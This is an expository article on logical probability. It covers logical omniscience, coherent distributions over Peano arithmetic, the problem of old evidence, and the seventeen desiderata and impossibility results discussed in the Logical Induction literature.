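# Logical probability: what a good theory would need, and whether expectation-reflection fits with the other requirements

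## Why assign probabilities to logical sentences at all?

A theory of logical probability is an account of how confident a reasoner should be of a mathematical or logical sentence that it has neither proved nor refuted. The subject combines logic and probability theory, which George Boole was already trying to unite in 1854. Statisticians and philosophers began working on the problem of unproved sentences around 1950. More recently, it has been taken up by researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers.

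Someone who has never computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of π will put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%. That seems sensible, but standard probability theory rules it out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the argument. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, arithmetic alone establishes it, so it follows from any premise, including 1+1=2. The laws of probability require P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, because P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A), and the first term is then just P(A). So if φ is true, a reasoner who is certain that 1+1=2 must also be certain of φ.

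If φ is false, the same argument applies to "not φ", so the reasoner must be certain that the digit is not a 7. The only permitted probabilities are 0 and 1, and the reasoner has not done the calculation that determines which is right. The same holds for any sentence that a proof or a finite calculation could settle. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for this demand that a reasoner be certain of every logical consequence of what it believes.

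The usual defence of the probability laws makes the problem worse. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a reasoner who breaks these laws is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that look fair at the reasoner's own odds but together lose money whatever happens. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the philosopher Ellery Eells noticed in 1990 that a bookie can set up such bets by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. For example, if the digit is a 7, so that φ is true, a reasoner who sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if φ is true will lose 90 cents.

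A person who had peeked into a sealed box could win money in the same way, and nobody would call the loser irrational. De Finetti's definition treats the two cases differently because the box could have held something else, so the seller could have profited in some possible outcome. The digit of π is the same in every possible outcome, so the seller loses 90 cents in all of them. The definition therefore counts someone as inconsistent for not having done a calculation.

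An obvious fix is to require P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a version of this in 1967, and the computer scientist Paul Christiano proposed another in 2014. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open the hard question of what probabilities to assign before the proof, when the reasoner suspects a connection but cannot yet show it.

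### Logical and empirical uncertainty

An observer who knows exactly what program a computer is running may still be unsure of its output, and Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this. The first is that the input may depend on a coin toss the observer did not see. This uncertainty is empirical. Thinking cannot reveal how the coin fell, but observation can, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, describes how observation reduces the uncertainty. The second is that the program may compute something the observer has not worked out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. This uncertainty is logical, meaning that it concerns what follows from things already known, and thinking alone could reduce it. Most practical problems involve both kinds.

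The phrase "logical probability" also has an older meaning. John Maynard Keynes in 1921 and Rudolf Carnap in 1950 used it, or something close to it, for the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, a kind of partial entailment. The evidence might be a run of black ravens and the hypothesis that the next raven will be black. In that tradition the relation of support is a matter of logic, but the hypothesis is usually about the physical world. Here φ is a mathematical sentence, and its probability describes somebody's state of opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that much of epistemology uses subjective probability functions this way. The older notion does not help with the digit either, because in Carnap's system evidence that entails a hypothesis supports it to degree 1, whether or not anyone has noticed the entailment.

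### Theories, completions and coherent distributions

Stating the problem exactly requires some vocabulary from logic. A formal language is a fixed set of symbols with rules for combining them into formulas. A sentence is a formula whose variables are all bound by a "for every" or a "there exists", so it makes a definite claim. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. A theory is a set of axioms and everything provable from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication and the principle of induction. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation.

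Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is consistent, it can neither prove nor disprove some sentences in its language, including the one that expresses PA's consistency. A completion of PA is a consistent extension that settles every sentence as true or false. PA has many completions. One contains exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and others contain falsehoods that PA cannot disprove, such as "PA is inconsistent".

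A coherent distribution assigns probabilities to sentences so that theorems get probability 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add. Haim Gaifman was the first to formalize this notion, in 1964. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses an equivalent description that is often easier to work with. A probability measure spreads a total weight of 1 over the completions of the theory, and the probability of a sentence is the weight of the completions that contain it.

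Two sentences are enough to see it at work. Let C be "PA is consistent", and let D be "PA with C added as an axiom is consistent". D implies C, because a contradiction derived from PA alone would also be a contradiction in the larger theory. So there are three kinds of completion:

| Kind of completion | C | D | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | true | true | 0.7 |
| Only C holds | true | false | 0.2 |
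| Neither holds | false | false | 0.1 |

Adding the weights of the completions that contain each sentence gives P(C) = 0.9 and P(D) = 0.7. The law P(D) ≤ P(C) holds automatically because every completion that contains D also contains C. Any other non-negative weights that sum to 1 would be just as coherent.

PA can compute digits of π, so it proves either φ or its negation, and every completion of PA agrees with that result. A coherent distribution over PA must therefore give φ probability 0 or 1. It can give intermediate probabilities only to sentences that PA leaves open, such as C and D, whereas a mathematician's doubts are mostly about sentences that the axioms may well settle but nobody has settled yet.

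Probabilities of sentences also yield expectations of quantities. A formula defines a quantity if the theory proves that exactly one number satisfies it; "ν² = 9 and ν > 0", for instance, defines 3. The expectation of a quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. If X is the number of true sentences among C and D, the weights above give 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.6. A real-valued quantity between 0 and 1 may have infinitely many possible values, so its expectation is defined as the limit, as k grows, of the average of the k probabilities that it exceeds 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to (k−1)/k. The probability of a sentence is the expectation of the quantity that is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. For the digit of π, a limited reasoner who assigns 10% to each of the ten possibilities has an expectation of 4.5, while under a coherent distribution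 the expectation is the digit itself.

### Sentences as numbers

PA is a theory about numbers, but it can also express facts about sentences and proofs, because these can be coded as numbers. One way is to number the symbols and code a string by using its symbols' numbers as exponents of successive primes. If "0" has number 1 and "=" has number 2, the string "0=0" gets the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the string. A proof is a finite list of strings, so it gets a code too. One can then check mechanically whether one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another, and a formula of arithmetic can express this relation. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) stresses that "PA proves φ", a remark from outside the theory, differs from the similar-looking arithmetical sentence "some number codes a PA proof of φ", which PA can use in its own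 proofs.

Coding allows a sentence to refer to itself. Let F be any property that a formula of arithmetic can express. For a number n that codes a formula with one free variable, let d(n) be the code of the sentence obtained by replacing that variable with n. Let k be the code of the formula F(d(x)), and let G be the sentence F(d(k)), obtained by replacing x with k. By the definition of d, d(k) is the code of G. So G is true exactly when its own code has the property F, and PA proves this equivalence.

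If F is "codes no sentence provable in PA", then G is Gödel's example of an undecided sentence, which is true exactly when PA does not prove it. If some formula of arithmetic defines the reasoner's own probabilities, F can instead be "codes a sentence with probability below 1/2". G is then true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below 1/2.

Logicians who study knowledge and belief often add a special symbol for "the agent believes that", and can limit what the symbol applies to. Garrabrant and colleagues instead get statements about beliefs from the recursion theorem, the counterpart of the diagonal lemma for computer programs. The awkward sentences are then ordinary arithmetical sentences containing very large numbers, so a reasoner that assigns probabilities to all arithmetical sentences has to assign probabilities to these too.

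### Conjectures and the digits nobody has computed

Mathematicians have degrees of confidence in unproved sentences. Most are fairly sure of the Riemann hypothesis, and they can often say what would make them surer. In work published in 2014, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant and colleagues write that this tempted them to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs are exactly 2 apart. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine how much to raise it, because a coherent distribution gave Zhang's theorem probability 1 all along, so conditioning on it changes nothing.

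Sometimes the probabilities are quite definite. The prime number theorem implies that roughly one in ln N of the whole numbers near N is prime, or about one in 2,300 for a thousand-digit number. This is a reasonable starting probability that a particular number of that size is prime, for someone who knows nothing else about it. If they notice that its last digit is odd, they should double the probability, because that rules out the even numbers, which are half of the candidates and include no large primes. They have updated their probability in a principled way by taking one step of a calculation, without observing the outside world.

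A probability for a mathematical sentence measures the opinion of a person with limited information, as does a probability for a coin that has already landed under somebody's hand. Some people object that mathematical truths have no probabilities, because a number is either prime or not and no chance process decided which. But the coin is also already heads or tails, and we can still be uncertain about it. Such opinions can be better or worse. For example, if a reasoner gives 10% to each of a thousand sentences about uncomputed digits, and about a hundred turn out true, the reasoner was well calibrated. The objection keeps some force for sentences like the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. No calculation will ever settle a bet on it, and a philosopher who doubts that there is a fact of the matter can reasonably ask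 what a probability of 0.4 would mean.

It is harder to say in general what makes an opinion good. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, observes that human mathematicians have no special trouble with mathematical uncertainty, and asks what characterises good reasoning under it if immunity to bad bets does not. The research program seeks a theory that would explain what mathematicians already do.

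### Reasoners who pay for their thinking

The British statistician I. J. Good is the first person known to have seen the conflict clearly. In 1950, according to Garrabrant and colleagues, he recognised that coherence requires logical omniscience and proposed a weaker condition for limited reasoners. In a 1967 exchange with Hacking, Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, wanted the theory extended to account for the cost of thinking. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, a reprint of his 1967 paper) opens with a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, which is meant to guide sensible betting, this person would have to compute the digit even if the computation cost more than the prize.

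Omniscience is harder to defend as a harmless ideal than the frictionless plane in physics. Physicists can estimate how far a real surface departs from the frictionless one and correct for it. The coherent probability of φ is 0 or 1, but a reasoner who has not computed the digit cannot tell whether 0.1 is close to it. A faster computer would not make the reasoner omniscient. *Embedded Agency* points out that no computable distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory, so any beliefs that an algorithm can produce must leave out some implications. The ideal is still useful as a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues ask that a reasoner's probabilities approach a coherent distribution as thinking time grows without bound, and ask for less at any finite time.

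Computational complexity theory is relevant to this problem, because deduction takes time and memory, but it cannot replace probabilities. It studies how the resources needed for a problem grow with its size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that complexity has to play a part in any answer, and later researchers have largely agreed. Logical induction, for example, defines good beliefs by what traders with limited computing time cannot exploit. But complexity theory classifies infinite families of questions. By its standards any single question is easy, because some very short program prints the right answer, so it cannot give someone betting on the 87,653rd digit a probability for that digit.

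*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) mentions the "pseudo-distributions" that computer scientists use to analyse the sum-of-squares algorithm, a general method for optimisation problems. These behave like probability distributions under every test of limited complexity, even where no real distribution fits them. The paper's larger goal is a decision theory that accounts for the resources that computation uses, and it describes existing models of resource-bounded reasoning as "somewhat ad-hoc".

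### Old evidence

Philosophers of science encountered logical omniscience through a different problem. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that Newtonian mechanics could not explain. Astronomers had known of the drift for decades, and physicists took the result as strong support for the new theory. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayesian confirmation theory cannot account for this support. In that theory, evidence E supports a hypothesis H when P(H given E) is greater than P(H). If E is already known, then P(E) = 1 and conditioning on E changes nothing, so P(H given E) = P(H), which means that known facts could never support a new theory.

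In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber traced the problem of old evidence to the assumption that reasoners are logically omniscient. In 1915, physicists learned that relativity implies the known drift of Mercury's perihelion. Garber added sentences of the form "H implies E" to the language and allowed the reasoner to be unsure of them, so that discovering the implication could raise the probability of H. In 2015, Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, extended the idea to hypotheses that explain the evidence without strictly implying it.

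The solution has not won general acceptance. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that Garber's approach and its successors have serious internal difficulties and cannot solve the problem, and that classical Bayesianism can handle it straightforwardly. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* finds the 2015 versions either unsound or poorly motivated. Old evidence is therefore a weaker reason for a theory of logical probability than it seemed in the 1980s. Still, Einstein learned something in 1915 by calculating with equations he already had. A coherent distribution cannot represent that learning, whatever role the discovery played in confirming his theory.

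In 2004, forty years after his work on coherence, Gaifman published a paper on reasoning with limited resources. He proposed requiring coherence only locally, over a restricted set of sentences and the deductions the reasoner can carry out. The probabilities then depend on which sentences are in the set, and can change when new ones are added.

### Agents that reason about agents

The most recent motive comes from the study of artificial agents. In 2015 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley. The abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), describes a reasoner that knows a programming language and a program but not the program's output. According to the abstract, no satisfactory theory of such reasoning yet exists, and building highly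 reliable artificial reasoners will require a better theory.

Programs that read one another's code are a natural case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Levine describes a program called FairBot that receives its opponent's source code and cooperates if it can find a proof in PA that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, which says that whenever PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", PA proves φ. Here φ is "both FairBots cooperate". If φ were provable, each program would find the proof it needs and cooperate. PA can prove this, so PA proves φ.

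However, FairBot has only two states, proof found and no proof found. Levine notes that an agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need graded confidence about what the program will do before any proof is available.

The agent may also be the program in question. Suppose a deterministic algorithm chooses among three actions by evaluating what would happen if it took each one. Its source code fixes its output, so two of the three suppositions contradict facts of arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein drew attention to this problem, as Garrabrant and colleagues recount. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, and a coherent distribution gives the two impossible actions probability 0, so the usual formula for conditioning on either one divides by zero. An algorithm uncertain of its own output could at least give all three actions positive probability and compare them.

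An agent deciding how long to think faces a similar difficulty. Another hour of computation is worthwhile only if it is likely to change the agent's estimate enough to matter. To judge that, the agent needs expectations about its later estimates. When a known program produces those estimates, they are mathematical quantities that the agent has not yet computed.

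## What should a good theory of logical probability do?

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a theory of logical probability is satisfactory, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a major obstacle in their 2016 paper. Researchers have instead proposed desiderata, properties that a good reasoner intuitively ought to have. The paper collects seventeen of them.

Some of these requirements are much older than the problem. Garrabrant and colleagues trace calibration back to Blaise Pascal, and self-trust to David Hilbert in 1902, when mathematicians were looking for logics that could be used to justify their own methods. Jaakko Hintikka proposed introspection in 1962 in his work on the logic of knowledge. Universal inductivity comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, and Abram Demski gave the first known formal statement of uniform non-dogmatism in 2012. The table groups all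 seventeen requirements by what they govern.

| Governs | Desideratum | What it means | Early source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Computable approximability | An algorithm assigns the probabilities and refines them over time | Good, 1950 |
| Computation | Efficiency | The algorithm is fast enough to use in practice | Aaronson, 2013 |
| Computation | Decision rationality | The reasoner spends its computing time on claims that matter for its decisions | Savage, 1967 |
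| Consistency | Coherence in the limit | With unlimited time, the probabilities approach a coherent distribution | Gaifman, 1964 |
| Consistency | Approximate coherence | The probabilities roughly respect logical relations at finite times too | Good, 1950 |
| Learning | Statistical patterns | Without better information, the reasoner goes by how often similar claims are true | Savage, 1967 |
| Learning | Calibration | About 30% of the claims given probability 30% are true, and so on | Pascal |
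| Learning | Gaifman inductivity | Confidence in "for every x, F(x)" approaches 1 as the reasoner sees all the instances | Gaifman, 1964 |
| Learning | Universal inductivity | With unlimited time, the reasoner predicts about as well as any computable predictor | Solomonoff, 1964 |
| Learning | Use of old evidence | A new theory gains support from known facts that it explains | Glymour, 1980 |
| Open-mindedness | Non-dogmatism | Only a proof or disproof justifies a probability of 1 or 0 | Carnap, 1962 |
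| Open-mindedness | Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list has a positive probability as a whole | Demski, 2012 |
| Self-knowledge | Introspection | A reasoner that knows something also knows that it knows it | Hintikka, 1962 |
| Self-knowledge | Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones | Hilbert, 1902 |
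| Other | Approximate Bayesianism | The reasoner has conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Good, 1950, on the difficulty |
| Other | Approximate inexploitability | No practicable betting strategy makes unlimited money from the reasoner | Hacking, 1967; Eells, 1990 |
| Other | Counterpossible questions | The reasoner gives sensible answers about what would follow from something impossible | Soares and Fallenstein, 2015 |

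### Computation

A reasoner can always learn more by thinking for longer, so a method for refining its beliefs never finishes. Computable approximability is therefore a condition on the process of refinement. It requires an algorithm that takes a day n and a sentence φ and returns Pₙ(φ), the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. If these values converge as n grows, their limit P∞(φ) is limit-computable, which means the algorithm's values approach it but we may never know how far off the current one is.

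A program that searches through all possible proofs in order of length meets this condition but fails efficiency, because it is too slow to help someone who has to place a bet this afternoon. A faster program can still fail decision rationality. For example, given ten minutes to advise on a bet about one digit of π, it might divide the time equally among a million sentences, nearly all of them irrelevant.

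Decision rationality is the requirement that the theory allow for the time and effort thinking takes, which Savage requested in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He wondered whether meeting this requirement would "entail paradox", and he had some reason to worry, because deciding how long to think also takes thought. Hacking replied that the difficulty was entirely general and not limited to the digits of π.

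### Consistency

Coherence in the limit requires P∞ to be a coherent distribution in Gaifman's sense. Suppose a reasoner gives every sentence probability 0 at first, lists all proofs, and raises each sentence to 1 when its proof appears. It eventually gives every theorem probability 1, but its limit is not coherent. Let C again be "PA is consistent", which PA neither proves nor refutes. C and "not C" stay at 0, while "C or not C" rises to 1. In a coherent distribution, the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add, so those of C and "not C" would sum to 1.

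Even a reasoner that is coherent in the limit can be useless in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program, prg, that takes a number and outputs a number. It gives only one output for each input, so "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1" cannot both be true. Suppose prg takes a thousand years to run on the input 7. A reasoner could give both sentences a probability of 100% until the program halts, then switch to the right values. Its probabilities would still be coherent in the limit, because a limit doesn't depend on what happens in any finite period. But for those thousand years, the reasoner would pay $2 for two tickets, each worth $1 if its sentence is true, even though at most one of them can pay out.

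Approximate coherence is meant to rule this out. Once a reasoner realises that two sentences can't both be true, its probabilities for them should add up to at most 1, even if it can't yet evaluate either.

We can make this precise by taking a sequence of cases and checking the nth case on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a reasoner assigns the probabilities p₁, p₂, … to the sentences φ₁, φ₂, … "in a timely manner" if, for every ε > 0, there is a day N after which |Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| is always less than ε. Similarly, we can require any excess of Pₙ("prg(n)=0") + Pₙ("prg(n)=1") over 1 to shrink to zero as n grows, even if running prg on n takes far longer than n days. This definition is weak because N can be enormous, so it guarantees nothing about the input 7 on any particular day.

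### Learning

A good reasoner would not be almost sure, without a reason, that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 9. It should give this claim, Savage's example, a probability of about 10%, because about a tenth of similar claims seem to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this requirement is difficult to state formally. Part of the difficulty is defining "similar". If the digit is in fact a 9, the claim also belongs to the class of true claims about digits, all of which are true. A definition has to consider only classes that a reasoner with limited time can identify.

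Calibration is easier to define. Among all the sentences to which the reasoner gave a probability between a and b, the fraction that are true should settle between a and b.

However, a reasoner can cheat by giving less than 100% to sentences it has already proved. Suppose it gives 80% to 100 sentences, of which only 60 are true. If it also gives 80% to 100 sentences it has proved, then 160 of the 200 are true, which is exactly 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prefer a stronger property, unbiasedness. A reasoner is unbiased if no efficient rule for selecting sentences can pick out a set on which its probabilities are too high or too low on average.

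A good reasoner can also look badly calibrated. In another of their examples, the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is tied to a different remote digit of π, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't compute these digits should give each sentence 50%. But when a block ends, it makes up more than 90% of the sequence so far, so the share of true sentences is then above 90% or below 10%. The definition of calibration therefore has to allow for frequencies that never converge.

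Gaifman inductivity concerns generalisations. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) works out when a coherent distribution P can learn one. Let U be a universal sentence, "for every x, F(x)", and let Aₙ be the conjunction of its first n instances. U implies Aₙ, so P(U given Aₙ) = P(U) / P(Aₙ). As n grows, P(Aₙ) never increases, and it approaches a limit L that is at least P(U). The quotient therefore approaches 1 exactly when L = P(U) and P(U) is positive. The Gaifman condition is that L = P(U) for every universal sentence U.

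Their example of failure is a reasoner who treats the colour of each raven as a fair coin toss. The probability that the first n ravens are all black is 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability that all ravens are black is 0. After a million black ravens, this reasoner still gives the next one a 50% chance of being black and is still certain that a non-black raven exists.

The same thing can happen in arithmetic. Let C be the statement that, for every x, x does not code a PA proof of a contradiction. If PA is consistent, it proves each instance of C, so a coherent distribution over PA gives probability 1 to every finite set of instances. The distribution described earlier has P(C) = 0.9, and conditioning on more instances never changes that, but Gaifman inductivity requires P(C) = 1.

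Universal inductivity is a standard for predicting sequences of 0s and 1s. Solomonoff's ideal predictor gives every computable sequence a positive probability, with higher probabilities for simpler sequences. Its total error is at most a constant more than that of any computable predictor, but no algorithm can compute it. It is called a universal semimeasure because its probabilities may add up to less than 1.

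To compare a logical reasoner with this ideal, one adds symbols b₁, b₂, … that appear in none of the axioms to the language. Let P∞(σ) be the limiting probability that these symbols spell out the string σ, and let M(σ) be the universal semimeasure's value for it. Garrabrant and colleagues require a positive constant K such that P∞(σ) ≥ K × M(σ) for every finite string σ. The coin-tossing reasoner fails this requirement too. It gives a string of n 1s the probability 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, while M never falls below some fixed positive value on these strings, because a short program prints 1s forever.

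A good theory should explain how old evidence can support a new hypothesis, as in the earlier example of Mercury's orbit. Garrabrant and colleagues say this problem arises because people think of good hypotheses late, whereas a perfect Bayesian tracks how well every hypothesis predicts the evidence from the start.

### Open-mindedness

If a reasoner assigns a hypothesis H a probability of 0, updating by Bayes' theorem can never raise it. P(H given E) is P(H and E) divided by P(E), and P(H and E) is 0 whenever P(H) is 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name "Cromwell's law" for the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 except for statements that are logically true or false. For a reasoner who is unsure about logic itself, the natural extension is to avoid 0 and 1 until the statement has been proved or disproved.

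Formally, if the theory doesn't prove φ then P∞(φ) < 1, and if it doesn't refute φ then P∞(φ) > 0. The condition applies to the limit, so a limited reasoner may give an unproved sentence a probability of 0 on some days as long as the limit is above 0. The proof-listing reasoner fails this condition because it leaves C at 0 forever.

Uniform non-dogmatism extends this to infinite sets of axioms. PA has infinitely many, because induction supplies a separate axiom for each formula. Suppose a reasoner assigns each axiom a probability of 90% given that the earlier ones are true. The first ten together then have a probability of about 35%, and the first hundred about 0.003%. Every finite set of axioms has a positive probability, but PA as a whole has probability 0, so the reasoner treats it as impossible.

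### Self-knowledge

A reasoner lacks introspection if it gives φ a probability of 90% but gives only 10% to "my probability for φ is above one half". Logicians have formalised the requirement of introspection in many ways, including reflection principles for probability distributions.

Garrabrant and colleagues doubt whether full introspection is desirable. Perhaps a reasoner should be allowed implicit knowledge, which it has without knowing that it has it. It's also unclear where the requirement stops. If knowing that 1 = 1 requires knowing that one knows it, then that second piece of knowledge requires a third, and so on without end. Each level gives the reasoner another sentence to evaluate, which takes computation, and beyond the first few levels the answers are unlikely to affect any decision. These doubts seem to count against unlimited introspection but not against all self-knowledge,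 because an agent deciding whether to think further about φ needs to be roughly right about how sure of φ it already is.

Self-trust means trusting one's own future reasoning. An agent lacks it if, before spending a month studying a conjecture, it would rather bet at today's odds than at the odds it will have reached by the end. Such an agent has no reason to do the work. Gödel, Kleene and Rosser showed in the 1930s that strong forms of self-trust are impossible for systems of formal proof, according to Garrabrant and colleagues. But human mathematicians trust their future reasoning fairly well most of the time, so a weaker, probabilistic form may be achievable.

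### Conditioning, betting and impossible suppositions

Approximate Bayesianism is harder for a limited reasoner than it looks. P(A given B) is usually defined as P(A and B) divided by P(B). A reasoner that hasn't yet noticed how its sentences are related might give "A and B" a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.4, and the formula then gives 1.25. The underlying problem, which Good and Glymour both discussed, is that satisfying coherence and Bayes' theorem exactly requires logical omniscience.

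Approximate inexploitability requires that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can exploit the reasoner. This limited trader replaces de Finetti's all-knowing bookie. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner that always trades tickets on "1+1=2" at 50 cents. A trader buys one ticket a day. Once a proof appears, every ticket is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day for as long as the reasoner keeps to its price. In their formal definition, a trader exploits the reasoner if the possible values of the trader's net worth, given what has been proved so far, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

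A counterpossible question is about what would follow if something impossible were true. Classical logic allows any answer, but some answers are more useful than others. For example, a mathematician could answer that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would lack a property called modularity. The known proof works by showing that the relevant curves have this property.

### A shorter list

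Hutter and colleagues started from a different problem. They wanted software to reason with uncertain knowledge, and asked what probability a sentence should have when one already has probabilities for some others. Their wish-list has six items. The distribution should:

- be consistent with the given knowledge;
- allow a consistent procedure for inference;
- agree with deductive logic when the probabilities are 0 and 1;
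- allow Bayesian inductive reasoning;
- learn in the limit;
- be able to confirm universal statements.

They translate this into coherence, the Gaifman condition, and a form of non-dogmatism that they name after Antoine Augustin Cournot. Cournot's principle is that an event of probability 0, singled out in advance, will not happen. The strong form of their condition requires positive probability for every sentence that is true in some model, a mathematical structure that the language could describe.

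The strong form conflicts with the Gaifman condition, as C again shows. If C has probability 1, then "PA is inconsistent" has probability 0, even though PA does not refute it. Hutter and colleagues therefore consider only what they call separating models. In arithmetic this means, roughly, that a "there exists" sentence counts as possible only if it could be true of a number that the language can name. If PA is consistent, no such number codes a proof of a contradiction, so "PA is inconsistent" may have probability 0. They prove that some distributions meet both this weaker condition and the Gaifman condition, and that these are exactly the distributions that can confirm every universal hypothesis that has a separating model. They also require open-mindedness only of the prior, the distribution held before any evidence, because evidence can properly rule a sentence out.

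All six items on their list can therefore be satisfied, but this doesn't help Savage's gambler, because none of them concerns the computation needed to find a digit of π. Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that many of the operations are incomputable and that approximating them is an open problem. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that this distribution has no computable approximation, so it fails the first requirement in the table.

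### Long lists or a single criterion?

Listing requirements helps researchers separate ideas that are easy to confuse, such as calibration and unbiasedness. It also gives them grounds for rejecting a proposal. Once the requirements are formal, researchers can prove which combinations are impossible.

Intuition judges requirements one at a time, so it can miss conflicts between them. For example, no coherent distribution over PA can satisfy both non-dogmatism and Gaifman inductivity on the sentence C, even though the first seems right when one thinks about unproved conjectures and the second when one thinks about ravens. Human mathematicians meet these requirements only roughly, so their example doesn't show that the whole list is achievable. A list also gives no way to decide which requirement matters most when two of them conflict.

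Garrabrant and colleagues drew up the list and also had an algorithm to present, so their choice of requirements could favor it. By their count, the algorithm meets twelve of the seventeen. But many of the requirements are decades older than the algorithm, and the list includes three that it fails and two for which they say the case is unclear.

The alternative is to look for one simple criterion from which many good properties follow. Ramsey and de Finetti did this for ordinary probability when they derived its laws from immunity to Dutch books. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only computable approximability and approximate inexploitability, and proved that ten other requirements on the list follow. Intuitively, if a quick method can find a pattern missing from the reasoner's prices, a trader can use that method to make money. Prices that no such trader can exploit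 must therefore come to reflect the pattern.

They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. The evidence is stronger the more the ten properties differ from each other. Calibration, statistical learning and approximate coherence are all ways of using every easily found pattern, so it is not very surprising that they occur together. Introspection and self-trust are stronger evidence, because the criterion doesn't mention the reasoner's beliefs about itself.

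Properties derived from a single criterion also inherit its weaknesses. The logical induction criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so a reasoner may lose any finite amount before it improves. Many of the derived properties hold only eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes. Using a single criterion also does not remove the need to choose between requirements. Garrabrant and colleagues report that computable approximability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity cannot all hold together, and they give up Gaifman inductivity in their algorithm.

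## Which of these requirements conflict even without self-reference?

Some combinations of coherence, computability, non-dogmatism and Gaifman inductivity are impossible, even though these requirements concern a reasoner's opinions about mathematics and not its opinions about itself. The proofs use self-reference only to construct a problematic program or sentence.

### Coherence and computability

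No algorithm can compute a coherent distribution over PA. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), a paper on approximating such distributions, argues that this is because they assign probability 1 to every theorem, including every true sentence of the form "this program outputs x". This is nearly a proof, because no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems. But a coherent distribution can also assign probability 1 to sentences that PA does not prove, so its values do not identify the theorems. Computing a probability to any chosen precision also doesn't always reveal whether it is exactly 1 or slightly less, so a proof has to work with approximate values.

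Suppose an algorithm could compute P(φ) to any precision for every sentence φ. We could then use it to find a number q that differs from P(φ) by less than 1/6. If q is greater than 1/2, then P(φ) is above 1/3, and we put φ in a high pile. Otherwise P(φ) is below 2/3, and we put φ in a low pile. Sentences that PA proves have probability 1, so they go in the high pile, and sentences that PA refutes have probability 0, so they go in the low pile. Undecided sentences can go in either. This procedure would therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones.

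If PA is consistent, no algorithm can sort every sentence into a high pile or a low pile so that everything PA proves goes in the high pile and everything it refutes goes in the low pile. If an algorithm could, we could use it to write a program D that takes the code of any program p and sorts the sentence "p outputs 0 when given its own code". D outputs 1 if the sentence goes in the high pile and 0 if it goes in the low pile. When D is given its own code, it sorts the sentence "D outputs 0 when given its own code". If this goes in the high pile, D outputs 1. PA can verify any calculation that finishes, so PA refutes the sentence, which should have gone in the low pile. If it goes in the low pile, D outputs 0, so PA proves the sentence, which should have gone in the high pile.

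*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves the same result differently. The proof uses a program that goes through all sentences in order and builds a list. At each step, the program adds either the sentence or its negation, whichever it first finds will keep the probability that the whole list is true above 0. At least one of the two always will, and the program can find it by calculating the probabilities precisely enough. The finished list is a completion of PA, but Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can produce one.

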